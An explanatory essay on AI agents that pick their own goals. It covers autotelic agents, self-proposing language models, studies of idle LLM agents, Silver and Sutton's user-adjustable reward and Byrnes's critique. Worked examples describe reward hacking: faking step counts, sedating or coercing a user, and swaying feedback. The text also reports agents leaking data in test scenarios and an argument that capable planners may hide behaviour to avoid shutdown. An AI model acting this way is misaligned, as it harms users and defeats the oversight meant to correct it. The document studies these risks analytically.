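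Changing the learning algorithm is one practical way to tell a learned reward from a learned update rule. Zheng and colleagues could move their intrinsic reward to a Q-learning agent, because every standard algorithm accepts a reward as input. This doesn't work for an update rule, which is itself the learning algorithm. DiscoRL learns an update rule, so it is strong evidence that machines can discover better ways to learn, but not an example of a machine learning a reward function.

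## Agents that generate and select their own goals

Unlike agents trained on a meta-learned intrinsic reward, some agents choose a goal, try to reach it, and then choose another. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) proposed calling these agents autotelic, from the Greek words for "self" and "goal", in their survey *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*.

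A novelty bonus of the kind described earlier doesn't make an agent autotelic. It rewards the agent for reaching unfamiliar states, but the agent has no representation of a state that it is trying to reach. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair. One part, z, is a compact description of the target, such as a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence. The other is a function that measures progress towards it. For a target location, this function is often

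R(s | z) = 1 if the distance from s to z is less than ε, and 0 otherwise

where s is the agent's current state and ε is a fixed threshold. Changing z changes the reward, so a single formula covers every target.

### A robot with three corners to visit

Suppose the delivery robot has no parcels today. Its designers have given it three possible targets (the garden corners by the hedge, the shed and the pond) and set ε to half a metre. The survey's general algorithm then works as follows.

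1. The robot observes where it is.
2. A goal sampler picks a corner.
3. The policy, which takes both the robot's position and the chosen corner as inputs, drives the robot. The software stores every step in memory.
4. The software draws a batch of stored steps and relabels some of them with other corners.
5. The reward function scores each step in the batch against the corner on its label.
6. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy.
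7. The software updates the goal sampler and, in more advanced agents, the reward function and the way the agent represents targets. Then the robot starts again.

Relabelling lets the robot learn from failed trips. Suppose the robot sets out for the shed but ends up by the hedge. The trip gets a reward of 0 for the target "shed", so it teaches the robot little. If the software changes the target to "hedge", the same steps become a successful example of getting there. Relabelling works only if the software can apply the reward function to any stored step and any target.

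### Choosing what to practise

The sampler could pick corners at random, but many trips would then go to corners that the robot has already mastered or can't reach. A common alternative is to favour targets with high learning progress (LP), the change in the robot's success rate over recent practice. One version in the survey also takes account of the current success rate, SR, and gives each target the value

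v = (1 − SR) × LP

Suppose the robot's records show the following.

| Corner | Earlier success | Recent success | LP | v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedge | 80% | 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Shed | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Pond | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 |

If the robot chooses in proportion to v, it goes to the shed on 92 per cent of trips, to the hedge on 8 per cent and never to the pond. It would then never detect that the pond had become easier to reach. So suppose it picks a corner at random on one trip in ten. It then goes to the shed on about 86 per cent of trips, to the hedge on 10 per cent and to the pond on 3 per cent.

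The pond shows why progress is a better guide than difficulty. A large dog sleeps in front of it on half of all days, and the robot cannot change that. A sampler that favoured targets of medium difficulty would send the robot there most often, because its success rate there is 50 per cent. Colas and colleagues point out this weakness and note that measuring progress helps to separate failures that practice could fix from those due to chance.

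The formula uses only the size of the change, not its direction. If someone leaves a hose across the route to the hedge and success there falls from 90 to 50 per cent, LP is 0.40 and v is 0.20. The robot then goes back to practising a corner it had nearly stopped visiting.

### Which parts the designers wrote

The robot chooses a corner for each trip and learns how to get there. Its designers wrote the list of corners, the half-metre test, the formula for v and the rule about random trips. None of these penalises crossing the lawn, so a robot that sets its own goals may still drive over it.

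The survey counts an agent as autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if engineers defined the available goals and the reward function. In most of the systems it covers, engineers defined both.

Some agents do learn the test for success. In one family of methods, the agent has a set of numbered skills with no behavior assigned to them at first. A second network, the discriminator, predicts which skill the agent is using from the states it visits. The agent gets reward when its skill is easy to identify. In the garden, skill 1 might become going to the hedge and skill 2 going to the pond, because those places are easy to tell apart. Nobody has to list the corners or write a test for reaching them. But researchers still chose the rule that skills should be distinguishable, and the skills learned this way may not be useful to the household.

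Agents usually sample targets that resemble what they have already encountered. IMAGINE, a system from 2020, also creates new ones by recombining parts of goal descriptions it already knows. If the garden robot knew the goals "drive behind the shed" and "stop beside the hedge", it could form the goal "stop behind the hedge" and try it. The survey reports that this improved both exploration and performance on new goals.

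Whether an agent counts as choosing its own goals can depend on where we draw its boundary, even when its code and behaviour stay the same. Agent57, another system from 2020, picks a setting at the start of each episode that balances the task's reward against intrinsic rewards. Its creators treat this as reward shaping that happens outside the agent. Colas and colleagues observe that Agent57 becomes autotelic if we count the mechanism that picks the setting as part of the agent.

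### A model that invents its own exercises

When language models train on problems with checkable answers, people usually have to collect the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a model invent them.

A single model plays two roles. As the proposer, it writes a short Python program and an input, and the computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it sees the program and must either predict the output from the input or find an input that produces a given output. In another exercise, the proposer writes several inputs and a description for an existing program. The solver sees the description and half of the input–output pairs, and must write a program that also works for the other half.

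Python verifies both the proposed programs and the solver's answers. A proposed program enters training only if it runs without errors, avoids a list of banned packages and gives the same output when run twice. The solver receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a penalty for a wrong or badly formatted one.

The proposer's reward depends on how the solver does. The model attempts each proposed exercise several times. If p is the share of attempts that succeed, a valid proposal earns

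1 − p if p is between 0 and 1, and 0 if p is exactly 0 or exactly 1

If the solver gets an exercise right in five of ten attempts, the proposer's reward is 0.5. If the solver gets it right only once, the reward is 0.9, and if the solver always succeeds or always fails, the reward is zero. The formula therefore gives the highest reward for exercises that the solver can only just solve, although Zhao and colleagues say that moderately difficult exercises receive the most.

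They also describe the model as proposing tasks that maximise its own learning progress. However, the reward depends only on the solver's present success rate, not on whether the solver improves. The proposer could therefore be rewarded for an equivalent of the sleeping dog. Suppose a program scrambles a long number in a way the solver can't work out, and returns whether the result is odd or even. The solver would guess correctly about half the time, and the proposer would earn about 0.5 for a task that teaches the solver nothing.

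The training still worked well. It began with one example program, which returned its input unchanged, and used no exercises written by people. A programming model with 7 billion parameters improved its average score on standard programming and mathematics tests from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model, trained on 57,000 collected problems, scored 48.6. However, three of the four comparison models trained on mathematics problems did better at mathematics. Larger models improved more, by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters and by 13.2 with 14 billion.

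In a further test on a general-purpose model with 7 billion parameters, the full method raised the average score from 39.8 to 46.8. Training only the solver, and not the proposer, still raised it to 45.4, so learning to choose good exercises added 1.4 points. Restricting the exercises to predicting outputs lowered the result to 43.3. In this experiment, the researchers' choice of exercise types mattered more than training the model to propose exercises.

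Zhao and colleagues also report an "uh-oh moment", in which a model based on Llama 3.1 wrote while reasoning that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They saw several such worrying passages and concluded that these systems still need oversight. The passage is a good reason to examine the model more closely, but it isn't much evidence that the model had acquired this aim. The model was rewarded for finding and solving exercises, and a language model can write about outsmarting humans because people have written about it so often. Evidence of an aim would have to come from what the model did, such as proposing exercises that served the aim but lowered its reward.

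### Language models with nothing to do

A language-model agent can choose tasks without further training if its instructions tell it to. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) cite the 2023 agent Voyager as earlier work that emphasised goal generation. They built their own agent on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It could read, write and list files, and it kept notes in a file that lasted between runs. At the start of each run it proposed a task, then planned, wrote code and looked at the results until it had finished.

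Left to itself over several runs, the agent wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter, a palindrome checker and several programs for recognising perfect numbers and squares. It did these tasks very well but was less good at choosing them. It sometimes didn't record that it had completed a task and proposed the same one again. It explored its files only if its instructions encouraged this, and then often got stuck reading the same ones. When a user asked for something more novel, it changed direction in the next run, but it didn't write the advice down, so the effect soon disappeared.

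Nachkov and colleagues give examples but no counts, and their model was small even for 2025. Szeider's *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) covers six leading models of that year: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. At the end of a cycle, the model wrote a note to itself, and the software started the next cycle with that note and the earlier history. The agents could store memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly. They could not run code or act on anything outside.

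Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. One o3 agent began by recalling what it knew about ant colonies, thought of a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, turned this into an algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it spent the last cycle reasoning through the code and found four bugs.

In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. In one, a Gemini agent predicted that it would begin its next cycle by messaging the operator about predictability. It instead began by reading its notes, and it called the failed prediction a fascinating result.

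In the remaining seven runs, the agent philosophised about its own nature. One Opus agent went from the Ship of Theseus to Gödel's theorems and then to theories of consciousness. When the operator mentioned being mortal, the agent concluded that the limited time gave their conversation more meaning.

The patterns depended strongly on the model. All six runs of GPT-5 and o3 produced projects, and all three Opus runs produced philosophy, while Grok's three runs each followed a different pattern.

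No agent asked for greater capabilities, tried to continue past the end of its session, or complained about its limited tools or about existing only in cycles. This is mildly reassuring about what these models did by default. The lack of requests is stronger evidence than the lack of escape attempts, because the agents could have asked the operator for more tools but had only a notebook and a message box to escape with.

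### How much the prompt and the training data explain

Szeider told the agents that they had no task and could do what they wanted, but also that each was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. Agents that explored were therefore following instructions. The operator also influenced some runs. When the Gemini agent asked what it was for, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate whatever interests it.

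GPT-5 built things while Opus philosophised, even though both models received the same instructions. The difference presumably comes mostly from their training, although some settings also differed. Szeider considers training data the most plausible explanation and does not claim that the agents are self-aware. The tasks that Nachkov and colleagues saw fit this explanation well, since palindrome checkers and temperature converters are standard beginners' exercises and common in training data.

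The runs' consistency is weaker evidence of a stable character than it looks, because every model ran at a temperature between 0 and 0.2. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each word. At low values, a model given the same prompt tends to start in the same way, so three similar runs are close to one run repeated. Grok's runs still differed at a temperature of 0, so the setting can't account for everything. A better test would use higher temperatures and several differently worded prompts.

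We can't conclude much from the agents' own accounts of their motives either. The Gemini agent described "a strong internal pull" towards its notes. Szeider had all six models rate how much conscious experience each run displayed, on a scale from 1 to 10. The ratings depended heavily on which model was judging, and a single run could receive anything from 1 to 9.

Knowing where a goal came from doesn't tell us whether the agent pursues it. One could test this by deleting half of the o3 agent's notes on ants, or by having the operator suggest a new topic, and seeing whether the agent returned to its project. The agent in the study by Nachkov and colleagues dropped its preferred kind of task after a brief comment from a user, which suggests the preference was weak.

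### What "intrinsic" means in "intrinsic value misalignment"

The word "intrinsic" also appears in research on harmful behaviour, with a different meaning. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, preprint, January 2026) uses "intrinsic value misalignment" for cases where an agent acts unethically although nobody has asked it to do harm, tampered with it or given it faulty equipment. The paper attributes such actions to the agent's internal decision process. The term is unrelated to intrinsic rewards and doesn't imply that the agent chose its own goal.

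Every agent in the experiment had a role and a situation to deal with. The researchers began with five motives, such as avoiding oversight, taking shortcuts and resisting shutdown, and five kinds of risky action, such as deception and leaking private data. For each combination, language models wrote detailed scenarios that contained an opportunity for the risky action and at least one acceptable alternative. After quality checks, 1,396 scenarios remained. In one example, an AI system summarises patient records in an overwhelmed hospital and has access to a tool that uploads files to an external service. The risky action is uploading the records to speed up the work.

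The researchers tested 21 models, with GPT-4o as the judge. On average, the agents took the risky action in 20.9 per cent of scenarios, with rates ranging from 10.7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 25.6 per cent for a small Qwen model. Data leaks were the most common risky action at 41.5 per cent, while blackmail occurred in 0.3 per cent. Human annotators agreed with the judge on whether the risky action had occurred in 95 per cent of the 60 cases they checked.

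The agents often seem to have taken risky actions that the same model would call unethical if asked. When the researchers described the risky action to GPT-4.1 and asked whether it was ethical, the model called it ethical in only 3.25 per cent of cases. As an agent in the full scenario, it took the action 20 per cent of the time.

These figures are good evidence that agents act unethically under pressure, but they don't show why. The researchers assigned the motives to the scenarios, and the reported rates count actions, so a leak in a "shortcut" scenario doesn't establish that the model wanted to save effort. When Chen and colleagues read 20 risky cases, they found that the agent had put something like efficiency ahead of safety in 16 of them. In the other four, it had misread what it was permitted to do or kept choosing risky tools for no reason connected with the task. Those four resemble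 what the paper calls malfunction, which its definition of "intrinsic" is meant to exclude.

Behaviour called "intrinsic" can still depend on the prompt. On a sample of 400 scenarios, GPT-4.1 took the risky action 25.75 per cent of the time when its instructions described it as risk-tolerant and 17 per cent when they described it as risk-averse.

### Three choices an agent might make

Saying that an AI "chooses its own goals" can mean at least three things. The agent may choose its next task, as the robot does when it heads for the shed. It may choose how to score success, for example by changing the half-metre threshold. Or it may choose the ultimate standard that its other choices serve. The systems described here differ in which of these choices the agent makes.

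| System | Next task | How success is scored | What matters finally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Garden robot | Robot chooses from three corners | Designers' half-metre test | Designers' formula for v |
| Discriminator methods (Colas and colleagues) | Agent chooses a skill | Agent learns the test, by a rule that designers wrote | Designers' rule that skills be distinguishable |
| Zhao and colleagues | Model invents it, within set types | Python | Researchers' rewards for proposing and solving |
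| Nachkov and colleagues | Agent chooses | Agent judges when it has finished | No choice shown |
| Szeider | Agent chooses | Agent sets its own tests | No choice shown |
| Chen and colleagues | Scenario supplies it | Separate judge | Not tested |

For the systems that learn by reinforcement, the last column gives the standard the designers built into training. The trained agent may pursue something else for its own sake, as the CoinRun agent did.

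Designers seldom let an agent that is still learning decide how to score itself, because it could raise its score by loosening the definition of success. Suppose the garden has a fourth corner behind a locked fence, where the robot's success rate is 0. If the robot could widen the threshold until half of its trips counted as successes, it would record an LP of 0.5 and a v of 0.25, about twice the value of practising the route to the shed, without having learned anything. The Gemini agent did something similar on a small scale. After its failed prediction, it decided that the action had still been in keeping with its nature, and next time it predicted only the general type of action it would take, which is easier to get right.

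None of these systems has been shown to choose its final goals. The o3 agent may have cared about ant algorithms for their own sake, or it may have been following an instruction to explore, and its behaviour over ten cycles fits both explanations. The systems do show that a machine can choose tasks well and sometimes learn its own test for success. As with meta-learned rewards, concluding that such a machine would also choose its final goals requires the further premise that it can revise the standard behind its choices. The garden robot can't, because its sampler ranks the corners by v but cannot choose the formula for v.

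## Silver and Sutton's proposal for a reward function that users adjust

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) describe an agent whose scoring formula, unlike the garden robot's, changes at the user's direction while the agent works. David Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that surpassed the best human Go players, and Richard Sutton won a Turing Award for helping to found reinforcement learning.

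Silver and Sutton expect future AI systems to learn mostly from their own actions over months or years, because AI companies are running out of human writing that could teach a strong system anything new. Such a system needs a reward even for open-ended jobs like improving somebody's health, where no program can check the answer.

### Rewards that measure consequences

An expert can grade a cake recipe without baking the cake. Silver and Sutton call this prejudgement and think it limits what an agent can learn, because the agent gets no credit for a good recipe that the expert underrates. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happened after the agent acted. Human opinion can still be a grounded reward if it concerns results, as when someone eats the cake and reports how it tasted. Most of the signals they list, such as heart rate, exam results, carbon dioxide levels and profit,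 don't require an opinion.

An agent that maximised only one of these signals would be hard to steer towards what a user wants. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest computing the reward with a neural network that turns the agent's interactions with the user and the environment into a single number. This number could depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or it might be an exam result if the user asks to learn Spanish. The user can also report how satisfied they are, and the software uses these reports to adjust the network.

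### A fitness assistant before and after a complaint

The chapter doesn't say how the network would combine the signals. The simplest way is a weighted sum, so suppose the reward for one day is

r = 0.2h + 0.5s + 1.0k

where h is the fall in resting heart rate since the start, in beats per minute, s is hours of sleep and k is thousands of steps. The assistant can recommend a hard programme with runs before dawn, or a gentle one.

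| Programme | h | s | k | Reward before complaint | Reward after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 4 | 6 | 18 | 21.8 | 16.4 |
| Gentle | 3 | 8 | 9 | 13.6 | 18.4 |

The assistant recommends the hard programme. Two weeks later the user reports being exhausted, and the software changes the weights to 0.2 for heart rate, 2.0 for sleep and 0.2 for steps. The gentle programme now scores higher. The user never had to write a formula, and after this one complaint the assistant can keep learning from the tracker's data for months. Silver and Sutton favour the scheme mainly because it lets a little human data direct a lot of automatic learning.

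One complaint doesn't determine the weights. With the heart-rate weight at 0.2, the gentle programme scores higher whenever the sleep weight is more than 4.5 times the step weight plus 0.1. Infinitely many combinations of weights meet this condition, and they produce different rankings of plans the user has never tried.

### One network under several descriptions

The network is a reward model in the sense that it is trained on the user's reports. If the software adjusts the weights until the network predicts the user's satisfaction, the network differs from the reward models used to train chatbots mainly in its inputs.

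Silver and Sutton also describe the arrangement as "bi-level optimisation", which is the structure of a meta-learned reward. The lower level trains the agent on the measured signals, and the upper level adjusts the network's weights to satisfy the user.

These two descriptions can lead to different weights. Suppose the user doesn't care about logging meals, but the assistant gives better advice when the user logs them. A network that captured only what the user cares about would give logging no weight. An upper level that evaluates weights by their results would reward the assistant for getting the user to log meals. Similarly, the search by Singh and colleagues found a reward function that penalised thirst, although only eating counted towards fitness.

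According to a footnote in the chapter, the user's feedback could instead be the agent's one overall reward, which the agent maximises by building an intrinsic reward from the measured signals. This use of "intrinsic" is standard if the network counts as part of the agent. In an April 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, Silver spoke of the system generating goals for itself. It would do so in a limited sense, because the user still picks the goal (better health) and the system picks how to score it.

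The chapter presents these as alternative descriptions of one sketch, so Silver and Sutton aren't confusing them. The choice still matters, because the agent maximises measured signals under one description and the user's approval under another. Evidence from meta-learned rewards also carries over less well than the shared structure suggests. The outer objective in Zheng and colleagues' grid worlds was a score that no agent could alter, whereas here it is the satisfaction of a person the agent talks to every day and might influence.

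### Silver's answer to the paperclip problem

In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the whole Earth. Silver and Sutton suggest that such an agent's reward function could change in response to signs of human concern, long before that point. They compare this to how people set goals for each other and revise them when someone exploits a loophole, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

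On the podcast, the presenter Hannah Fry asked Silver about an agent that minimises her resting heart rate, since the lowest possible value is zero. Silver replied that the person could tell the system they were starting to feel uncomfortable. He said that if the system's overall goal was to support human wellbeing, and it understood people's signals of distress and happiness, it would switch to a different combination of measurements as soon as the paperclips began to upset people. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

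Fry's example is harder for the proposal than Silver's answer suggests, because a person whose heart has stopped can't give feedback. Distress can also be hard to read, since a grimace on a treadmill may mean pain or just effort. Correction works only if someone survives the harm, notices it and connects it to the AI. Their feedback must then reach the network unaltered, some setting of the weights must lead to better behaviour, and the agent must follow the new reward. The exhausting fitness programme meets all these conditions, and for mistakes of that kind an adjustable reward is plainly better than a fixed one.

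The chapter also says that agents that depend on physical experience can improve only so quickly. A new drug, for example, still needs real trials, however fast an AI can design it. But Silver and Sutton accept that agents acting alone for long periods give people fewer chances to step in, and that moving away from human data may make AI systems harder to interpret.

### Gaming the measurements

The most detailed reply came from Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of agents that learn by reinforcement and plan ahead. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably be of this type. He argues that the reward proposal would produce an agent that is indifferent to whether people live or die and cooperates only while cooperating benefits it.

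He begins by looking for bad ways to raise each signal. An agent could attach the step counter to a paint shaker, drug the user to sleep, or threaten to kill the user unless they exercise. It could bribe or threaten whoever runs the Spanish exam. The general worry is widely shared. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) compares reward hacking to King Midas's wish and describes it as a chief concern in AI alignment.

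The fitness formula shows how retuning can fail. Suppose a paint shaker registers 60,000 steps a day while the user sleeps for eight hours and doesn't exercise. That scores 64 under the old weights and 28 under the new ones, so it beats both honest programmes under either set of weights. Sedating the user for 16 hours a day scores only 8 under the old weights. Under the new weights, adopted because the user complained of tiredness, it scores 32, the highest of the four plans.

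Byrnes applies this to the two-level version. He imagines a network with 100 weights, one for each real-world measurement, and an upper level that picks the weights using the user's feedback. He calls the space of possible settings a "100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible, a sophisticated way of choosing between them doesn't help.

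Byrnes's examples don't prove that every setting is bad. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists but says nobody has one. Designers could also do better than a plain weighted sum. If the formula counts at most 8 hours of sleep and 10,000 steps, then under the new weights sedation scores 16.0 and the shaker 18.0, both below the gentle programme's 18.4. But adding a pill that lowers the resting heart rate by 10 beats would bring the shaker back up to 20.0. Byrnes expects each patch to leave some other trick available.

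The user could also complain about the pill. When the agent had only two honest programmes to choose from, one complaint was enough to correct the reward. Each further trick needs another complaint, and the user has to recognise the trick first. So the objection is weak against an assistant that can only give advice, and much stronger against one that can order medicine or control the tracker.

### Influencing the user

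The footnote suggests that the user's approval is the agent's overall reward. Byrnes points out that the agent could then score well by forcing the user to approve. It could also change the user into someone who approves more easily. Silver's signals of happiness and distress have the same weakness.

An agent that maximises the measured signals gains nothing directly from approval, but it may still have a reason to interfere with feedback. Silver and Sutton want agents to plan with a world model, a learned simulation that predicts the results of their actions. A health assistant's model would predict changes in heart rate and sleep, and also future conversations with the user, so the assistant could foresee the complaint about exhaustion. By its present weights, each day is worth 21.8 if the user never complains and 13.6 if the user does. The assistant would therefore gain 8.2 a day by convincing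 the user that exhaustion is a sign of progress.

Designers could remove this motive by making the planner ignore its own effect on feedback. But this would also make the planner worse at predicting when its behaviour will upset people, and the chapter lists adapting to people's distress as one of the safety benefits.

Another option is to reward only short-term results. An agent concerned with the user's fitness over the next hour has little to gain from taking control of the user's life. Byrnes accepts that this might help, but says it gives up the long-term planning that makes these agents attractive. He notes that Silver's colleagues at Google DeepMind had been studying a method of this kind, called MONA. Their paper treats effective strategies that people can't understand as a danger, while Silver and Sutton treat them as a benefit.

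### When the agent's values lag behind the reward

Byrnes raises a problem that would remain even if nobody could game the signals and the user always gave honest feedback. An agent that plans ahead generally rates its plans with a learned value function, because the real reward arrives only after it has acted. Training keeps the value function close to the reward in familiar situations, but the two can differ in new situations, which an agent prized for inventive plans will often consider. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts, even though taking it would be highly rewarding.

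After the complaint, for example, the new reward favours sleep, but the assistant's value function was learned over weeks when steps counted most. So the assistant may keep recommending dawn runs for a while.

In the comments on his essay, Byrnes said that an agent that never stops learning usually corrects such errors. For example, the assistant recommends another run, gets a poor reward and rates running lower next time. Byrnes named two exceptions. The first is an irreversible action, such as the agent copying itself to another computer or editing its own reward function, where correction comes too late. The second is when the agent avoids the situations that would correct it. If the assistant has come to rate questions about the user's mood poorly, it will stop asking them and never find out that they would now earn reward.

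In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as Patel's *Richard Sutton*, Sutton said that researchers have very few automated techniques for making a network generalise well, and that modern deep learning uses none of them. He thinks that when a network does generalise well, it's because people kept adjusting it until it did. He was talking about capability, but the same point applies to an agent's values. If he is right, we can't count on training to extend an updated reward to new situations as the user would want.

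### How long correction keeps working

People have been correcting reward functions by trial and error for years. They train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off if it misbehaves, change the reward and try again. In one boat-racing game, an agent collected points by spinning in circles, which a designer could fix by rewarding progress around the course. Byrnes expects this loop to work for a good while, but to fail once an agent plans well enough to treat being switched off or edited as an obstacle, because it can then hide what it is doing. He expects designers to respond to any earlier warning signs by just patching the reward again.

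One commenter on the essay suggested that a defender of Silver might concede that the alignment problem is real and that the sketch doesn't solve it, but argue that researchers will have time to improve on the sketch before AI systems can do irreparable damage. Byrnes replied that this argument also assumes the problem has a practical solution, which nobody can be sure of until someone finds one.

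Another commenter argued that gaming the reward would hold back capabilities too. An AI that writes impressive papers with false results is not much use, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes disagreed, saying that a company could have a person press a reward button only after checking that the AI had really earned a billion dollars. This would train a very profitable agent, and it would work until the agent could seize the button. He thought it would not produce trustworthy alignment research, because wrong arguments often convince people in that field.

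Both sides therefore accept that correction works now. They disagree about whether it will stop working before researchers have something better. Successful corrections of today's agents can't settle that disagreement, because both sides predict them.

The objections also have a limited scope, because Byrnes is describing agents that get nearly all their behaviour from reinforcement learning. He treats a language model's apparent kindness as some evidence of real good behaviour, with caveats, because the model learned by imitating human text. A language model further trained on a user-adjusted reward would fall somewhere between these two cases, depending on how much that training changed it.

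Sutton and Byrnes exchanged replies on X in April 2025. In the later interview, Sutton told Patel that the reward function is "arbitrary", and gave the examples of winning for a chess program and perhaps getting nuts for a squirrel. He would add an intrinsic reward for understanding the environment better. Patel suggested giving AIs good values, as parents do with children. Sutton asked whether there are any universal values that everyone could agree on, and later added that change should be voluntary and not imposed on people. He didn't discuss agents gaming their reward signal in these remarks, though an agent that coerced its user would violate his condition that change be voluntary.

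Sutton also seems less committed to AI that users can steer than the chapter suggests. According to Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he argued in 2023 that granting advanced AI agents autonomy may one day be desirable, and even necessary.

### Experiments on the separate parts

Silver and Sutton present their idea as one possible approach and report no experiment that tests all of it, but they cite work on its parts. One example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

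This is strong evidence that agents can learn from a grounded signal, but no user adjusted AlphaProof's reward, and a proof checker can't be swayed into accepting an invalid proof. The chapter says that earlier reinforcement learning agents never moved from simulated problems with precise rewards to open-ended problems with ill-defined ones. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* also notes that reasoning models had become much better at mathematics without necessarily improving at creative tasks.

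The best support for adjusting a reward function over time comes from Christiano and colleagues, whose reward models captured more of the task when comparisons continued throughout training. But their agents could not interact with the people judging them, and according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, each new round of feedback helps less than the last.

Zheng and colleagues showed that two-level training can find useful rewards, but they updated their reward function 200,000 times. A user who gave feedback once a day would need almost 550 years to match that. Developers could train the network on thousands of other users first, so that each new user only had to adjust it slightly. At first the network would reflect those other users' priorities, and it would mostly continue to do so if the new user rarely complained.

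The chapter's footnote on intrinsic rewards cites a 2004 paper by Chentanez, Barto and Singh. Andrew Barto wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning with Sutton. In IBM's *Pioneering reinforcement learning researcher contemplates AI's future*, he says he hopes reinforcement learning can lead an AI to adopt its users' values, but he doesn't have a prescription for how to do this.

More recent projects also cover only parts of the proposal. Chu's MeRLa freezes its learned term before the policy trains, so users can't keep adjusting it. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have cofounded a company, Oak Lab. They aim to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, but an agent could do that with a fixed reward function.

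Researchers could test the whole proposal in simulation, with a simulated user who has a hidden level of wellbeing and periodically reports on it, and an agent that can give advice, tamper with the tracker or influence the reports. They could then compare fixed weights with adjustable ones while making the agent a steadily better planner. If Silver and Sutton are right, the adjustable weights should keep improving the user's hidden wellbeing. If Byrnes is right, they would help at first, but wellbeing would collapse beyond some level of planning ability while the reports stayed positive.

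## The argument that advanced AI must learn its utility function

Silver and Sutton propose an adjustable reward function because they think it would work better than a fixed one. *AGI will have learnt reward models* (2022), an essay written at the AI company Conjecture, makes a stronger claim. It argues that nobody could write a fixed rule that scores outcomes correctly in the real world, so an advanced AI will have to learn one. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most of what people can.)

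The essay calls this rule a utility function, which in the terms used so far is a reward function that an agent uses to choose among plans. The essay treats "reward" and "utility" as equivalent, apart from possible subtleties when the future is infinite. *Utility versus Reward function* gives an example. Suppose a garden robot will run forever, and its utility is 1 if it never crosses the lawn and 0 if it ever does. One way to turn this utility into rewards is to give the robot, at each step, the change in its expected utility, assuming that it follows some default policy from then on. If the default policy eventually crosses the lawn, the expected utility is always 0, so every reward is 0 and the robot has no reason to stay off the lawn. A robot with a finite life would still receive the missing 1 at the end, so this doesn't affect the main argument.

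### Why a fixed rule would break

The essay argues against building an agent known as a wrapper mind. Such an agent observes its surroundings, updates its picture of the world, drafts plans and simulates the result of each. It then scores each result with a utility function that never changes, and carries out the plan with the highest score.

1. An agent that plans needs a function that scores the futures it imagines.
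2. The function's input must be either the agent's observations or its internal picture of the world.
3. For a complex goal, a fixed function of observations fails.
4. A fixed function of the internal picture also fails, because the picture changes as the agent learns.
5. The agent must therefore learn the function from examples of situations and their utilities.
6. A learned function, unlike a wrapper mind's, can change with the agent's experience.

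To see the problem with defining utility by observations, suppose the robot gains utility whenever its camera shows a parcel on the doorstep. After one delivery, it would lose utility by looking away to fetch the next parcel, so it would keep looking at the first. A new camera would change all the images and break the function. For a goal like filling the universe with paperclips, the designers wouldn't know what images success would produce.

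Suppose instead that the function refers to the robot's map and gives utility for a parcel in cell 212, the doorstep. The robot can now look away. But if it later redraws its map in terms of rooms and surfaces, cell 212 no longer exists. To prevent this, the designers would have to know in advance how the finished robot will represent the world. The essay calls this probably impossible for a future superintelligence, but acknowledges that it cannot prove it. It makes an exception for games like chess and Go, where the rules never change and "win" is easy to program.

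The staring problem arises only if utility depends on what the robot sees at that moment. A function of everything it has ever seen could take account of parcels it delivered earlier. But the function would need its own internal picture to work out the state of the world from old images, so designers would run into the difficulty with internal pictures. They could also write the function in human concepts and have the agent learn which of its internal states match them. The essay counts this as a learned utility function too, which seems fair, since mistakes in the matching would change what the agent values.

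### Correction, drift and generalisation

According to the essay, if an agent has misunderstood what people want, they could correct it after deployment by giving it better examples. But unlucky experiences or accumulated noise could also make its utility function drift away from what people want.

Many arguments about AI risk assume that an AI's abilities will carry over to new situations while its good behaviour won't. The essay replies that if the same kind of neural network learns both, both should carry over about equally well. It notes that GPT-3 already seemed to have a decent grasp of common-sense morality. (It also appeals to human evolution.)

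The essay's main concern is that a planner searches for the plan with the highest score, so it tends to find plans that the utility function scores too highly by mistake. The essay predicts that such an agent would act incoherently, because its plans would fit noise in the function instead of some consistent alien goal. It concludes that the quality of an agent's utility function limits the agent's power.

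### Four meanings in one argument

One commenter on the essay objected that it uses several notions interchangeably:

- a changing utility function with which an outside observer describes an agent's choices
- a value function that the agent updates from experience
- a prediction, made inside the agent, of the reward it will receive
- a reward model that engineers use as the reward function in training

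If a "learned utility function" is only a description, every agent has one. *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* shows, as Armstrong and Mindermann do, that every policy maximises some utility function. A description also can't support the essay's conclusion about correction, because giving an agent new examples doesn't change a utility function that exists only in an observer's description.

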